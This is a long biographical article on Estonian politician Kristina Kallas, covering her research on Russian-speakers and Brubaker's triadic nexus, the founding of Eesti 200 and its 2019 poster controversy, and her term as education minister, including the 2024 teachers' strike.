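# Kristina Kallas: from research on Estonia's Russian-speakers to minister of education

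## Research on Estonia's Russian-speakers, to 2016

Kristina Kallas is an Estonian political scientist who leads the liberal party Eesti 200 and has been Minister of Education and Research since April 2023. She was born in 1976 in the north-eastern town of Kiviõli. She is not related to Kaja Kallas, the former prime minister in whose cabinet she first served. Before entering politics, she worked mainly on relations between ethnic Estonians and the country's large Russian-speaking population.

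### Settlement, citizenship and schools

Most of Estonia's Russian-speaking population came with Soviet rule. At the end of the Second World War, ethnic Estonians still made up more than 95 per cent of the inhabitants, according to *Estonia's Fractured Social Landscape* (Krawatzek and Matevosyan 2026), a report from the Berlin research institute ZOiS. By 1989 their share had dropped below two-thirds, because industrial workers, administrators and soldiers had moved in from other parts of the Soviet Union. The newcomers settled in towns. According to *Who Are They?*, Russian-speakers came to make up half the population of Tallinn, the capital, and a solid majority in the industrial cities of the north-east. The 2021 census counted about 374,000 Russian-speakers, about 27 per cent of Estonia's population.

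Estonia's leaders in 1991 held that they were restoring the pre-war republic. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2017), an American think tank, calls this principle restorationism. It treats the Soviet period as an illegal occupation, so the lawful body of citizens was the one that existed before it. People who had held Estonian citizenship before 16 June 1940 and their descendants received it automatically. Most Soviet-era settlers did not, and had to apply for naturalisation. Some took Russian citizenship instead, and others took none. According to Krawatzek and Matevosyan, 66,592 residents still had no settled citizenship at the end of 2021, and another 81,695 were citizens of Russia.

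The rule directly affects politics because only citizens elect the Riigikogu, the 101-member parliament. A party needs 5 per cent of the national vote to share in the seats distributed by party list. For decades, many Russian-speakers could vote for their town council but not in parliamentary elections.

Schooling also kept the two populations apart. Estonian children went to Estonian schools and most others to Russian-language ones, and in Soviet times the separation continued through university and into workplaces where everyone spoke the same language. It persisted after independence. In 2018 a Russian-language school could still operate if it taught 60 per cent of subjects in Estonian in grades 10 to 12, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Integration Policy & Perceptions in Estonia* (2018).

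Narva, on the river that forms the Russian border, is the extreme case. *Understanding Narva & Identity* recounts how the Soviet authorities replaced the city's Estonian population with Russian-speakers from elsewhere. Kallas spoke on a panel about Narva held by the online magazine Deep Baltic (2017). At the time, more than 90 per cent of residents spoke Russian and fewer than half held Estonian citizenship.

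### From history to policy analysis

Kallas earned a first degree in history from the University of Tartu in 2000 and a master's in the subject from the Central European University in Budapest in 2002. Her master's thesis, on how interethnic relations formed in Soviet Estonia, already dealt with the theme of her later research. From 1998 she was the national contact person for the European Union's research programme at the Archimedes Foundation. The Estonian Government's official biography gives 2001 as the end of that job, while the curriculum vitae in her doctoral dissertation, *Revisiting the triadic nexus* (2016), gives 2002. She then spent four years as a senior consultant at the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

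Kallas moved into research in 2007, when she took a one-year post at the University of Tartu and joined the board of the Institute of Baltic Studies, a policy research organisation in Tartu, on which she served until 2015. At the institute she led the Estonian part of a seven-country European project on young adult immigrants, interviewing 30 young people, and later coordinated the 2015 integration monitoring, a recurring survey that the Ministry of Culture commissions. According to her speaker's biography from the Estonian Institute of Human Rights, she had also advised the government on its national integration strategies since 2007.

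Kallas served on the board of the Estonian Refugee Council from 2011 to 2015, but sources differ on her role. Her official biography lists her as a "member of the board", the CV in her dissertation as founder and head of the board, and a 2015 notice from University of Tartu Narva College as chair. These accounts are compatible, since a chair is also a member, and the two documents from the time both give the higher post. In 2014 Kallas also went to Ukraine twice as an election observer, and then coordinated Estonian aid to people displaced by the fighting in the east.

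### Brubaker's three nationalisms

Kallas defended her dissertation in Tartu on 26 September 2016. It consists of four articles, written over about seven years, and an introduction that fits them into one model, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker's "triadic nexus".

Brubaker's 1996 book *Nationalism Reframed* dealt with the states that emerged from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. In each he looked for three nationalisms that provoke one another. One is the nationalism of the new state, whose leaders distinguish a "core nation" from the citizenry as a whole and regard the state as that nation's property. They also think the core nation is weak in numbers, wealth or culture, so they adopt policies to promote it, which they justify as a remedy for past oppression. Brubaker called such a state "nationalising" because its leaders are still trying to bring people, territory and culture into line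 with the nation-state they believe they have.

The minority's spokespeople oppose this with a nationalism of their own, asking the state to recognise the minority as a distinct nationality and to grant it cultural or political rights. The remaining nationalism comes from across the border, from what Brubaker called the external national homeland. Its politicians declare that the minority belongs to their own nation and claim a right to watch over it. A state becomes a homeland in this sense only if its leaders make that claim and act on it, even where there is shared ancestry.

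In Brubaker's model, each corner of the triangle is an arena where parties, movements and individuals compete to speak for the whole, so "the minority" may include people who want protection from abroad and others who do not. The model can apply even when a government does not pursue nationalising policies, provided that the minority and the homeland believe it does. Brubaker thought this made the arrangement unstable, and held that similar tensions between the world wars had helped cause the second.

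He also traced it to Soviet policy, which later users of the model often leave out. Soviet officials had assigned each republic to a titular nation and recorded every citizen's ethnicity in their papers. As a result, politicians in 1991 already saw each republic as belonging to its titular nation, and minorities were used to thinking of themselves as nationalities.

In 2002 David Smith proposed adding a fourth actor to the triangle, the international community, meaning chiefly the European Union, the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). In 2006 Vello Pettai, the Tartu political scientist who supervised Kallas's dissertation, redrew the triangle as a pyramid, which has six relationships between its corners instead of three. Brubaker replied in 2011 that such bodies act mainly on the nationalising state and are better treated as the setting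 in which the other three actors operate. Kallas describes this dispute and uses the four-actor version.

### The four studies

Each article addresses one question about one relationship, and together they cover three of the six relationships. Two concern the Estonian state and its Russian-speakers.

In a 2010 chapter, Kallas and Kristjan Kaldur, a colleague at the institute, asked what practices and public language had alienated and excluded Russian-speakers. They drew on official statistics, survey reports and policy documents. They began with the citizenship and language laws, which changed who could hold which jobs, who rose in the professions and who took part in politics. Leading politicians also often called Russian-speakers "occupiers" or "colonists". Many Russian-speakers left the country in the first decade of independence.

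In a 2012 chapter, Kallas examined how far the integration policy that began in 1998 had departed from this. She found little departure at first. Under the first programme, only Russian-speakers were expected to change, by assimilating. The second envisaged change on both sides, though still from the standpoint of a single Estonian culture. Later documents dropped the phrase "common Estonian core" and replaced "non-Estonians" with "permanent resident population". The Migration Policy Institute notes that the Estonian term for non-Estonians, *muulased*, can be an insult. Officials also stopped treating Russian-speakers as temporary colonial labour and began to treat them as immigrants who would stay. Kallas cites a less generous reading by the political scientist Tove Malloy, who saw that change as a way to avoid granting the recognition that a national minority could demand.

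In the oldest of the four, written in 2009, Kallas and Pettai examined how and with what tools international bodies had influenced Estonian policy. They compared the demands in EU accession reports and OSCE statements with what Estonian governments then did. They found that integration was originally Estonia's own idea, but that no Estonian government could easily drop it once the EU had written it into binding accession documents. The EU's leverage weakened when Estonia joined in 2004.

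The remaining study, *Claiming the diaspora* (Kallas 2016), is the only one with new data. Published in a peer-reviewed journal of the European Centre for Minority Issues, it examined how Estonian Russians themselves saw Russia's claim on them. For about a decade, the Russian government had been moving from declarations about protecting "compatriots" to funded programmes, under the name *Russkiy Mir* ("Russian world"). Most research had treated this as an instrument of Russian foreign policy, and few researchers had asked the supposed compatriots for their views.

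Kallas used the integration monitoring surveys of 2011 and 2015 to gauge attitudes in the general population. To interpret the survey results, she added seven in-depth interviews in Tallinn with leaders of the compatriot movement and activists and analysts close to it, and four focus groups of Russian-speaking residents of Narva and Tallinn in September and October 2015. Following the political scientist Ammon Cheskin, she distinguished political ties to Russia from cultural ones, because a person may be attached to Russia in one respect and indifferent in the other.

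The main result was that Russian-speakers had weak political and territorial ties to Russia and a strong attachment to Estonia as a place. Their cultural and linguistic ties to Russia were also strong, though weaker on every count among the young. The compatriot movement had not become a political force, partly because its leaders quarrelled, and many of the people it claimed to represent were suspicious of Moscow's interest in them. An identity was forming around the Russian language and Russian cultural heritage, however, and Kallas thought Russia could gain real influence over it through cultural projects, even where its political appeals failed.

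### Where the conflict comes from

The dissertation's main claim rests on a mismatch between Brubaker's account and the timing of Russia's claims. In that account, a homeland's politicians speak up when a neighbouring state presses on their kin, so Russia's claims should have eased as Estonian policy softened. Kallas argues that policy did soften, as Estonia went from an exclusionary state to an "assimilationist" one, which still pressed Russian-speakers to become more Estonian but no longer shut them out. By the 2011 census and the 2015 monitoring, younger Russian-speakers were more often citizens than their elders and spoke better Estonian. They earned about as much as Estonians their age and had similar trust in state institutions.

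Russia's claims grew even as their supposed cause faded, which makes them hard to explain as a reaction. They also shifted from protecting a minority's rights to declaring Russian-speakers abroad a core part of a Russian nation "divided by borders". Kallas concluded that the driving force of the conflict had passed from Estonia, the nationalising state, to Russia, the homeland. The University of Tartu's notice of her public defence, *PhD defence of Kristina Kallas*, identifies Russia as the new "main protagonist".

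If this is right, much international policy was aimed at the wrong government. Accession conditions and minority-rights monitoring could influence governments that wanted to join international organisations, but they gave the EU and the OSCE little influence over Russia. Even if the Estonian government had met every obligation, that would not have settled the matter. The result for Estonian Russians was pressure from Estonia to assimilate and from Russia to become a diaspora.

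### Objections to the model and the evidence

Taras Kuzio, a political scientist who writes on Ukraine, had objected in 2001 that the term "nationalising state" explains little. He argued that Western democracies had also pressed one language and culture on their populations, only a century or so earlier, so the term singles out post-communist states for something all nation-states have done. It also seems to apply only where there are Russian-speakers, since Tatars, Jews and Armenians in the same countries did not regard those countries as nationalising. Kallas answers that this supports Brubaker, who considers a state nationalising when others in the nexus perceive it that way.

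The answer is faithful to Brubaker, but it makes the dissertation's argument harder to support. If perception is the test, the claim that Estonia became less nationalising needs evidence that Russian-speakers came to see it that way, and Kallas concedes that no recent study had asked them. Instead, she cites their trust in institutions, their identification with Estonia and their limited wish to leave as indirect evidence.

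Pettai had a deeper objection. He thought it almost impossible to derive general hypotheses from the model, because there are rival factions at every corner and perceptions count as much as deeds. Kallas largely agrees with Pettai, her supervisor, and proposes to keep the nexus as a conceptual framework for describing how the parties relate to each other, not as a theory of why conflicts break out. That seems sensible, but the main claim, that Russia had become the driving force, is about causes, which a descriptive framework cannot establish. The claim therefore has to rest on the sequence of events in Estonia.

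The evidence on this point is suggestive but not decisive. The claim depends most on relations between the Estonian and Russian governments, and none of the four articles is devoted to those. Kallas also writes that Estonian politicians had turned the minority into a security issue, often to win or keep power, and she leaves open whether they or Russia did more to raise the tension. The interviews and focus groups are few, and the interviewees came from in and around the compatriot movement, so the general findings about attitudes depend on the surveys.

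The study also covers only one country. A year before the defence, University of Tartu Narva College had described a thesis on Estonia, Germany and Macedonia, which might have shown whether the shift was peculiar to Russia's neighbours. A later conference paper by Miki Golchev of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem compares Narva with Crimea, two places with Russian-speaking majorities of over 70 per cent but very different outcomes. It examines whether the degree of integration affects how far Russia takes its compatriot policy.

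Kallas had also advised on Estonia's integration strategies since 2007, and by the time of the defence she chaired the council of the state's integration foundation. Her involvement is a reason to seek a second opinion on the favourable account of recent policy, though it does not make that account wrong. The Estonian Human Development Report (2017) is more sober. It found that statelessness was falling very slowly, even among young people born in Estonia who spoke Estonian, and that Estonian Russians felt inequality between the ethnic groups had grown markedly over the previous five years. It also names Estonians' low willingness to involve minorities in social and cultural life as an important obstacle, a finding it takes from the monitoring study Kallas had coordinated.

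### Later findings

After becoming a party politician, Kallas returned to the subject in a magazine article (Kallas, 2021). She argued that Estonian Russians' understanding of themselves had shifted since 2016, and criticised President Kersti Kaljulaid for addressing them, in effect, as different people who needed to understand Estonians.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a much harder test of the dissertation's findings. In autumn 2025, Krawatzek and Matevosyan surveyed 2,062 people, about half of them with a Russian background. They defined Russian background by where a person's family had grown up, not by language, so their group only partly overlaps with the one Kallas studied.

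Younger and older Russian-speakers still differed in their views. Nearly half of Russian-background respondents aged 18 to 34 agreed that Estonia had been forced into the Soviet Union, compared with about a third of those aged 35 to 65 and more than three-quarters of people without a Russian background. For 55 per cent of the older group, 9 May chiefly meant victory over Nazi Germany, as it does in Russian official commemoration, compared with roughly a third of the younger group. About 60 per cent of the younger group thought the electoral system worked well, against 44 per cent of the older group. Yet a third of the younger group usually did not vote, which is some evidence against the view that this generation is growing closer to the rest of the population.

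Views on the war differ widely by background at every age. More than half of respondents without a Russian background strongly agreed that Russia alone was to blame for the escalation, compared with a quarter of the younger Russian-background group and fewer than a fifth of the older one. When asked to divide ten points among countries according to the threat they posed, nearly 30 per cent of the older group gave Russia none. Many people, most of them with a Russian background, would not answer the question about blame, which the authors attribute more to caution than to lack of an opinion. The answers do not show loyalty to Moscow, but they make it harder to separate cultural ties from political views as sharply as Kallas did in 2016.

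Krawatzek and Matevosyan also disagree with the dissertation about the direction of Estonian policy. They argue that the government now treats Russian-speakers primarily as a possible security threat and has responded with more restrictive measures and more pressure to assimilate. They single out the change to Estonian-language schooling, which Kallas has overseen as minister, as having strengthened a sense of exclusion among some Russian-speakers.

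## Narva College and the founding of Eesti 200, 2015–2022

Kallas became director of Narva College on 1 September 2015, a year before defending her dissertation. The college trains teachers for schools whose pupils have different first languages, so its courses affect how well Russian-speaking children learn Estonian. Mart Noorma, then the University of Tartu's vice-rector for academic affairs, said that because of its location, the college also had to help integrate the two nationalities and work with Russian institutions as well as Estonian and European universities. This political task gives the director a public role that the head of a regional college would not normally have.

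The post was open because Katri Raik, who had led the college for most of the previous 15 years, had moved to the Academy of Security Sciences. The interior minister chose her as the academy's rector from nine candidates, according to the Estonian Ministry of the Interior's *Katri Raik to become Rector of the Academy of Security Sciences* (2015). Kallas started as acting director, and the university's rector promised a new competition for the permanent post. The Estonian Government's biography lists her as director from 2015 to 2019 but gives no date for her permanent appointment.

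When University of Tartu Narva College announced Kallas as its new director, it said she wanted to offer the best training in Estonia for teaching in a multilingual school. She also wanted more students to graduate on time. The main obstacle was the Estonian proficiency exam, so she planned to make language teaching more efficient. She also planned to extend the college's partnerships across the Russian border, a delicate aim eighteen months after Russia had annexed Crimea. The announcement set no numerical targets, so there is little to measure her directorship against.

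During the same years Kallas chaired the supervisory board of the Integration Foundation, the state body that carries out much of Estonia's integration policy. She also advised foreign governments through the OSCE, whose pressure on Estonia she had studied for her dissertation. She helped Kyrgyzstan's presidential administration evaluate its integration programme in 2016, worked with the Moldovan government on its ethnic policy in 2019, and helped evaluate Georgia's multilingual education and integration policy in 2020.

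### From manifesto to party

Kallas had stood for parliament once before, in 2015, as a Social Democrat candidate in Ida-Viru County, the region around Narva. She won 291 votes, according to The Baltic Times' *New political movement Estonia 200 established* (2018).

On 3 May 2018, the daily Postimees published a manifesto by Kallas and four others: Priit Alamäe, founder of the IT company Nortal; Indrek Nuume, a director at LHV Bank; Küllike Saar, who ran a children's hospital fund; and Kristiina Tõnisson, head of the University of Tartu's political science institute. They called themselves Eesti 200, after the Estonia they hoped to shape for its 200th birthday. Of the five, only Alamäe had belonged to a party. He had left the conservative Pro Patria and Res Publica Union in 2017 after 20 years, along with Margus Tsahkna, a member of parliament who also took part in the new group.

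Kallas told reporters at first that the group did not seek power: "Our ambition is to enter the political discussion as a pressure group." She said there would be no need for another party if the existing ones took up the group's ideas, but conceded that without a party it might have little influence. The other parties were friendly, and Prime Minister Jüri Ratas of the Centre Party wished the newcomers strength, according to *Political parties react to new contender in race for 2019 elections* from ERR News, part of Estonia's public broadcaster. In August the members decided to form a party.

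The manifesto called for less bureaucracy, further digitisation of the state and an incentive-based health system. By October critics were objecting that it offered little new, and that the group closely resembled earlier conservative projects or the Reform Party of previous years. Analysts expected the group to take votes mainly from the moderate parties, above all Reform, according to ERR News' *Kristina Kallas to run for chairwoman of Estonia 200*.

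The founding congress met on 3 November 2018, when the party had 543 members, 43 more than the law required. The congress elected Kallas chair with 177 votes. ERR News' *Estonia 200 established as new political party, to run for Riigikogu* describes a programme called "Winds of Change", which called for reforming the state, health care and social services, and for ending inequality in education. The party also promised to preserve the Estonian language and culture. In her speech Kallas, herself a political scientist, complained that the existing parties had grown alike and that "Politics has become a political science job".

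Schools were the party's most distinctive issue. Kallas called the existing arrangement segregation and wanted Estonian- and Russian-speaking children to attend the same schools. According to Kramer's *The rise, death and rebirth of Eesti 200* (2020), she pointed out that 69 per cent of Estonians worked only among their own ethnic group, and the language inspectorate found in 2018 that 600 of the 3,200 teachers in Russian-language schools did not know Estonian well enough. In 2017, the Estonian Human Development Report had also identified the divided school system as the main cause of the two groups' separate social networks.

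A common school could still mean different things. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* (2019), from a research group that studies disinformation, describes the proposal as teaching in Estonian only, whatever the pupils' first language. It adds that the Reform Party had already brought such a reform to parliament, which approved a draft resolution in December 2018. Igor Taro, a member of the Eesti 200 board, placed more emphasis on activities children would share, such as football and rehearsals for the national song festival. The difference mattered to Russian-speaking parents because the Estonian-only version would end their children's schooling in Russian.

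### The tram-stop posters

On the morning of 7 January 2019, eight weeks before the parliamentary election, six posters divided the Hobujaama tram stop in central Tallinn in two. Blue posters on the left read "Here only Estonians" and red ones on the right read "Here only Russians", in both languages. None named an advertiser, but each half carried a telephone number. Callers heard a disguised voice say that the speaker was running in the election, that "we Estonians" or "we Russians" had to stick together, and that callers should stand on the right side.

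Every party except Eesti 200 denied involvement. Postimees' *Estonia 200 provocative posters* reports that Eesti 200's press officer would neither confirm nor deny involvement, and that the party's leaders then stopped answering. By evening someone had covered some of the posters with stickers reading "Different languages, one people", according to ERR News' *Controversial ads at Tallinn tram stop replaced by Estonia 200 ads*. Early on Tuesday the party put up replacements reading "Estonians and Russians. Attend one school." and "Estonians and Russians. Attend one party."

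Kallas took responsibility at a press conference that day. She said the posters had shown people a division that Estonia had left unresolved for 28 years. Children went to separate schools and kindergartens, adults worked in separate places and watched separate television channels, and the two groups even celebrated the new year at different times. She had written to party members that the posters held up a mirror to society, and that the angry reaction proved they had touched a sore spot.

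Many critics agreed about the problem but disliked the method. Viktoria Ladõnskaja-Kubits, a Russian-Estonian politician from Pro Patria, compared it to hitting a woman in the face and then observing that domestic violence still exists. Raik, by then interior minister, said the posters reminded her of Nazi Germany. The political analyst Rein Toomla called them a "student-level joke" and thought an election campaign should avoid trickery.

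Other critics attacked the policy itself, for opposing reasons. The justice minister, Urmas Reinsalu, argued that the party's long-term plan would end the Estonian nation state. Alisa Blincova, a United Left Party candidate and campaigner for Russian-language schools, compared the posters to racial segregation in the United States and condemned the plan to teach every child in Estonian.

Prime Minister Ratas brought up Russia, where television was already showing the posters without explanation, according to RFE/RL's *'Only Estonians Here'*. A presenter on the state channel Rossiya 24 said the world had probably seen nothing like it since apartheid. The damage was more limited than this suggests. DFRLab found no common line in the state media. Sputnik Estonia ran a dozen items, most of them hostile opinion pieces, while RIA Novosti published one, and a Rossiya 24 talk show was fairly moderate.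 Russia's foreign ministry did not comment.

Kallas gave her fullest reply in an interview on ETV's *Ringvaade* on Tuesday evening. She apologised to the people the posters had hurt, but defended the decision to put them up. She said that social scientists, herself included, had described the division politely for years and nobody had acted. Russia had meanwhile been exploiting it, she argued, so keeping quiet for fear of Russian propaganda would mean never solving it. She told Reinsalu, in reply, that people decide their own ethnic identity, that Estonians and Russians would both remain, and that isolation was the greater danger to the nation state. She also asked whether anyone would have called it a political trick if artists had put up the same posters.

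She had less to say about the anonymity. When the interviewer pointed out that the Advertising Act requires an advertisement to show who is behind it, Kallas replied that the city of Tallinn had approved the posters and that she could not say how identifiable an advertiser had to be. The city's spokesman had told Postimees that the advertising company, JCDecaux, was responsible for the content. The anonymity also weakens the claim that the public reaction proved the party's point, because for a whole day people were reacting to what looked like a real appeal to vote by ethnicity, and the recorded messages reinforced that impression.

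In a television debate on 9 January, Kallas said of the hurt among Russian-speakers, "We could not see that coming". This is surprising, because she had studied them for a decade and had written about the public language that alienated them. Veronika Kalmus, a sociologist at the University of Tartu, thought such hurt was highly probable because relations between the two groups are among the most sensitive subjects for both. She also saw a risk that people could misread the message because its form was complicated. But she judged that the campaign had achieved two of its aims, attracting attention and putting segregation back on the public agenda. The University of Tartu's *Researchers on controversial political ads by Eesti 200* collects her view with those of colleagues, including Vello Pettai, who had supervised Kallas's dissertation. Pettai saw an attempt by the party to look serious by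 talking about hard problems instead of promising higher pensions.

The party also lost members over the affair. Seventeen left that week and seven joined, according to The Baltic Times' *Head of Integration Foundation quits Estonia 200* (2019), although Kallas said that unprocessed applications made up the difference. The most awkward departure was that of Irene Kaosaar, head of the Integration Foundation. She still agreed that children could study together, but called the posters "a project to attract attention, not an integration project". The party had not consulted her about them.

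### The 2019 election and the end of the directorship

Eesti 200 won 24,448 votes, or 4.4 per cent, on 3 March 2019, according to the official results at valimised.ee (2019). The threshold was just over 28,057 votes, so the party fell about 3,600 short and won no seats. Kallas had headed its list in the Tallinn district that covers the City Centre, Lasnamäe and Pirita.

Kramer blames the posters, which he says scared off Russian-speakers and cut the party's support from 7 per cent in mid-December to 2 per cent in the first poll after they appeared. The timing fits, but he gives no breakdown of the polls by language, and the party's share of the vote in March was about twice its share in that poll. ERR News' *Poster campaign non-story in itself, but could prove watershed*, an opinion piece from January, had predicted little effect on polling day. The party missed the threshold by so little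 that even a modest loss of support could have been decisive.

Four days after the election, Kallas announced she would resign as director of Narva College. She had decided to stay on as party chair and said nobody had time to lead two organisations properly. During the campaign she had taken unpaid leave while Mai-Liis Palginõmm ran the college. According to ERR News' *Kristina Kallas to remain in politics, resign as director of Narva College*, she denied that the university had pressed her to go and planned to continue there as a researcher on integration. The government's biography lists her as a researcher at the university from 2019.

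Eesti 200 did worse in the European election in May, winning 10,700 votes (3.2 per cent) and no seat. The governing coalition then gave the party a chance to gain support. Ratas had kept the Centre Party in power by joining with Pro Patria (now Isamaa) and EKRE, a far-right party hostile to Russian-speakers, although many Russian-speakers had voted for Centre. By February 2020 Eesti 200 was polling at 14 per cent.

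Kramer attributes the recovery partly to a turn towards local concerns in Ida-Viru County, where many jobs depend on mining and burning oil shale. Kallas accepted that the industry would have to close, but argued that the region needed something to replace it first and that the government had no plan. Members re-elected her as chair in 2020. The party had started as a pressure group, but Kallas now told the assembly that "Estonia 200 will form the next government," as quoted in ERR News' *Estonia 200 elects new board, Kristina Kallas continues as chairman*.

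### "Us" and "them"

In April 2021 Kallas published the magazine article *Russians in Estonia. We are not “them”, we are “us”*, in which she criticised President Kersti Kaljulaid's Independence Day speech for addressing Russian-speakers as outsiders. She saw the irritation this caused as a sign of progress (Kallas, 2021). Three decades earlier, such speeches had barely mentioned Russian-speakers. About ten years before the article, a special greeting to "Russian-speaking compatriots" had drawn applause. By 2021 many listeners, especially younger ones, disliked being addressed separately at all.

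Kallas dates the change to 2014. When Russia annexed Crimea, foreign journalists went to Narva to see whether it might be next, and found residents who resented the comparison and wanted to be left alone. The article attributes this mainly to economic growth and public services. Schools, health care and social security worked reasonably well, so Russian-speakers had as much to lose from upheaval as Estonians did. Kallas considers this the major difference between Estonia and Ukraine.

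Integration was still incomplete, according to the article. Inequalities in income and access to top jobs remained, as did the problem of citizenship, and Russia still had some influence through language, culture and the media. Kallas traces the remaining cultural divide partly to Soviet ideas about nationality and to separate schooling. This is compatible with giving public services most of the credit for integration, because people may feel attached to the state after using a good clinic without getting to know their Estonian neighbours.

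The essay is thin evidence. It relies on a journalist's remark, the reaction of a broadcast audience and the author's observations, and the author was leading a party that wanted the votes of the people it describes. But it helps explain the anger in 2019. If Russian-speakers had come to dislike being singled out, a poster telling them where to stand was almost bound to offend them, whatever it was meant to show.

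### Tartu and the loss of the leadership

That autumn Kallas ran for mayor of Tartu, Estonia's second city. Her platform was mostly about business and the environment, according to ERR News' *Eesti 200 chairman to run for mayor of Tartu in local elections*. She wanted more companies, particularly in educational technology, so that students would stay after graduating, and she promised better cycle lanes and parks.

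Eesti 200 took 15.9 per cent of the vote in Tartu and eight council seats. Kallas won 2,993 votes, nearly half the party's total and more than any other candidate except the sitting mayor, Urmas Klaas of Reform, who had 6,424. The figures come from ERR News' *Reform wins in Tartu, Eesti 200 makes breakthrough*. Kallas has sat on the city council since. Nationwide, the party won 6 per cent of the vote but did not take control of any municipality, according to Postimees' *Center's pyrrhic victory and domination of election coalitions*.

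In 2022 Kallas was preparing the party for the next general election. The party had just under 900 members and planned to spend about a million euros, up from around €600,000 in 2019. She promised "completely new lists" of candidates, according to ERR News' *Eesti 200 expanding budget, candidate list for March general election*. There was speculation that former president Kaljulaid might be a candidate.

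Kallas did not lead the party into that election. In October 2022 Lauri Hussar, a former editor-in-chief of Postimees, defeated her for the chair by 101 votes to 94. A third candidate, the party's youth organiser Hendrik Terras, had withdrawn and asked his supporters to back Hussar, which may have decided so close a vote. ERR News' *Gallery* reports no quarrel over policy. It notes that the party's support had slipped somewhat from its peak, though it still often polled ahead of Isamaa and the Social Democrats, the government's two junior parties.

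## Parliament, government and party leadership, 2023–2026

Eesti 200 entered parliament at its second attempt, in the election of 5 March 2023. It won 81,332 votes (13.3 per cent) and 14 of the 101 seats, according to electoral office figures in the final report of ODIHR, the OSCE's election-monitoring office. Only the Reform Party, EKRE and the Centre Party won more seats. Nearly two-thirds of Eesti 200's votes were cast online, compared with about half for all parties together.

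Kallas, by then vice-chair under Hussar, stood in Tartu. ERR News' *Jõgeva and Tartu counties lists* had called her a "shoo-in" to head the party's list there. She won 4,288 votes, about 1,300 more than in the mayoral race of 2021. To win a seat outright, a candidate must reach the district quota, the number of valid votes divided by the number of seats. In Tartu the quota was about 6,100, and only the mayor, Urmas Klaas, reached it. Kallas got in through her party, whose 9,043 votes in the city earned it one seat. Tõnis Lukas of Isamaa, the education minister she was about to replace, also won a seat there.

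She had to give up her seat within weeks, because a sitting member of parliament may not serve as a minister. Under the law on members' status in Riigi Teataja, the state gazette, joining the government suspends a member's mandate. A substitute takes the seat, and the minister gets it back on leaving office. When the government changed in July 2024, for example, Kaja Kallas and her finance minister, Mart Võrklaev, returned to parliament, while Ando Kiviberg of Eesti 200 and Madis Timpson of Reform took the oath as substitutes, according to the Riigikogu. Kristina Kallas therefore has no vote in parliament while she is a minister, and someone else leads her party's group there.

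### Three coalitions

On 12 April 2023 the Riigikogu gave Kaja Kallas 59 votes to form a government of Reform, Eesti 200 and the Social Democrats, according to the Government of Estonia's *Kaja Kallas receives parliamentary approval to form government* (2023). The three parties held 60 seats. The cabinet took office on 17 April with seven ministers from Reform and three from each partner, according to The Baltic Guide. Kristina Kallas became minister of education and research, and Margus Tsahkna, who had been with Eesti 200 from the start, became foreign minister.

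The education minister is responsible for schools, research, youth and language policy. Kallas had to carry out a law on Estonian-language schooling that parliament had already passed in December 2022. She could propose a budget for the ministry and decide how to spend it, but the whole cabinet set its size. This limit became important within a year, when teachers asked for more than the ministry's budget could cover.

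Kristen Michal, also of Reform, replaced Kaja Kallas as prime minister in July 2024. The same three parties stayed in government, now with seven ministers from Reform, four from the Social Democrats and three from Eesti 200, according to ERR News' *Estonia's new government sworn in*. Kristina Kallas was sworn in again on 23 July and kept her ministry.

The coalition lost the Social Democrats in 2025. Reform and Eesti 200 signed their own agreement, and five new ministers took the oath the next day, as The Baltic Times' *5 new ministers sworn in before parlt* reports. Two of them came from Eesti 200. Igor Taro became interior minister, and Hendrik Terras took regional affairs and agriculture. The party now held five of the 13 cabinet posts, a large share for a party that had won 14 seats. The two remaining partners had won 51 seats between them in 2023, the minimum for a majority. Kristina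 Kallas again stayed on as education minister.

### The teachers' strike

The first serious conflict of Kallas's term was over teachers' pay. Estonian politicians had long said that teachers should earn 120 per cent of the national average wage. Tsahkna, who chaired Eesti 200 during the strike, spoke of the "empty promises of all political parties" on this point (*Finmin making it seem like strike is only education minister's problem*, The Baltic Times, 2024).

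Relations with teachers were already poor by November 2023. When asked at a press conference about a strike, Prime Minister Kaja Kallas suggested that teachers use it to speak up for the new car tax, so that the state could afford to pay them more. She soon apologised for the remark, calling it insensitive and pointless, according to Report's *Estonian Prime Minister Kaja Kallas apologizes to teachers* (2023).

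Kristina Kallas wanted a long-term agreement on education, with pay as one part of it. Lukas, now deputy chair of the parliamentary committee dealing with the dispute, thought a strike could be avoided. In The Baltic Times' *Estonian parlt committee*, he argued that the teachers had been flexible and that some changes to their workload and careers would need no extra money.

The Estonian Education Personnel Union called an open-ended strike from 22 January 2024, demanding a minimum salary of €1,950 a month. It would settle for €1,835 if the government immediately opened talks on a collective agreement for 2025 to 2027, according to *Estonia*, an item from Via Baltica, a news service on the Baltic states. Teachers in Tartu joined only in sympathy because they had just signed an agreement with the city.

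On the first day, 9,471 teachers at 330 schools stopped work, by the union's count, and many rallied outside parliament. The union expected the number to reach 18,176 two days later, when kindergarten and vocational teachers were due to join. According to Via Baltica, the union's chair, Reemo Voltri, said the teacher shortage was endangering the quality of education. This was the union's best argument, because it made low pay a problem for pupils as well as staff.

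By then the union had lowered its demands to a compromise that would cost €10.8 million in 2024. Kristina Kallas took it to the cabinet, but she told reporters that the coalition partners could not agree (The Baltic Times, *Estonian education minister promises response to teachers' compromise proposal today*, 2024). They disagreed about whose budget should cover the cost. Kaja Kallas and Võrklaev held that it was the education ministry's responsibility. The ministry replied that it did not have the money and asked other ministries to contribute. Estonian World's *Estonia’s historic teachers’ strike ends* puts the amount it raised at €5.7 million. Tsahkna accused Võrklaev of making the strike look like Kristina Kallas's problem alone.

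On 25 January, the fourth day of the strike, Kallas also presented the cabinet with six planned reforms to reduce teachers' workload, reorganise the school network and set up career and salary models. Most were to be ready as draft laws in February or March. The prime minister welcomed them as restructuring that governments had put off for years, according to the Government of Estonia's *Government presented with overview of education reforms* (2024). The reforms may well have been overdue, but they offered teachers no pay rise that winter.

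The government offered the €5.7 million on 30 January and the union accepted it the same day. The minimum salary rose by €17 to €1,820, and the two sides agreed to start talks on raising teachers' average pay to 120 per cent of the national average by 2027. Lessons resumed on 31 January, but teachers had to wait for the increase because parliament first had to amend the state budget. The union called the deal imperfect and warned that it might act again if the talks lacked substance or money, according to WageIndicator's *Estonia* (2024).

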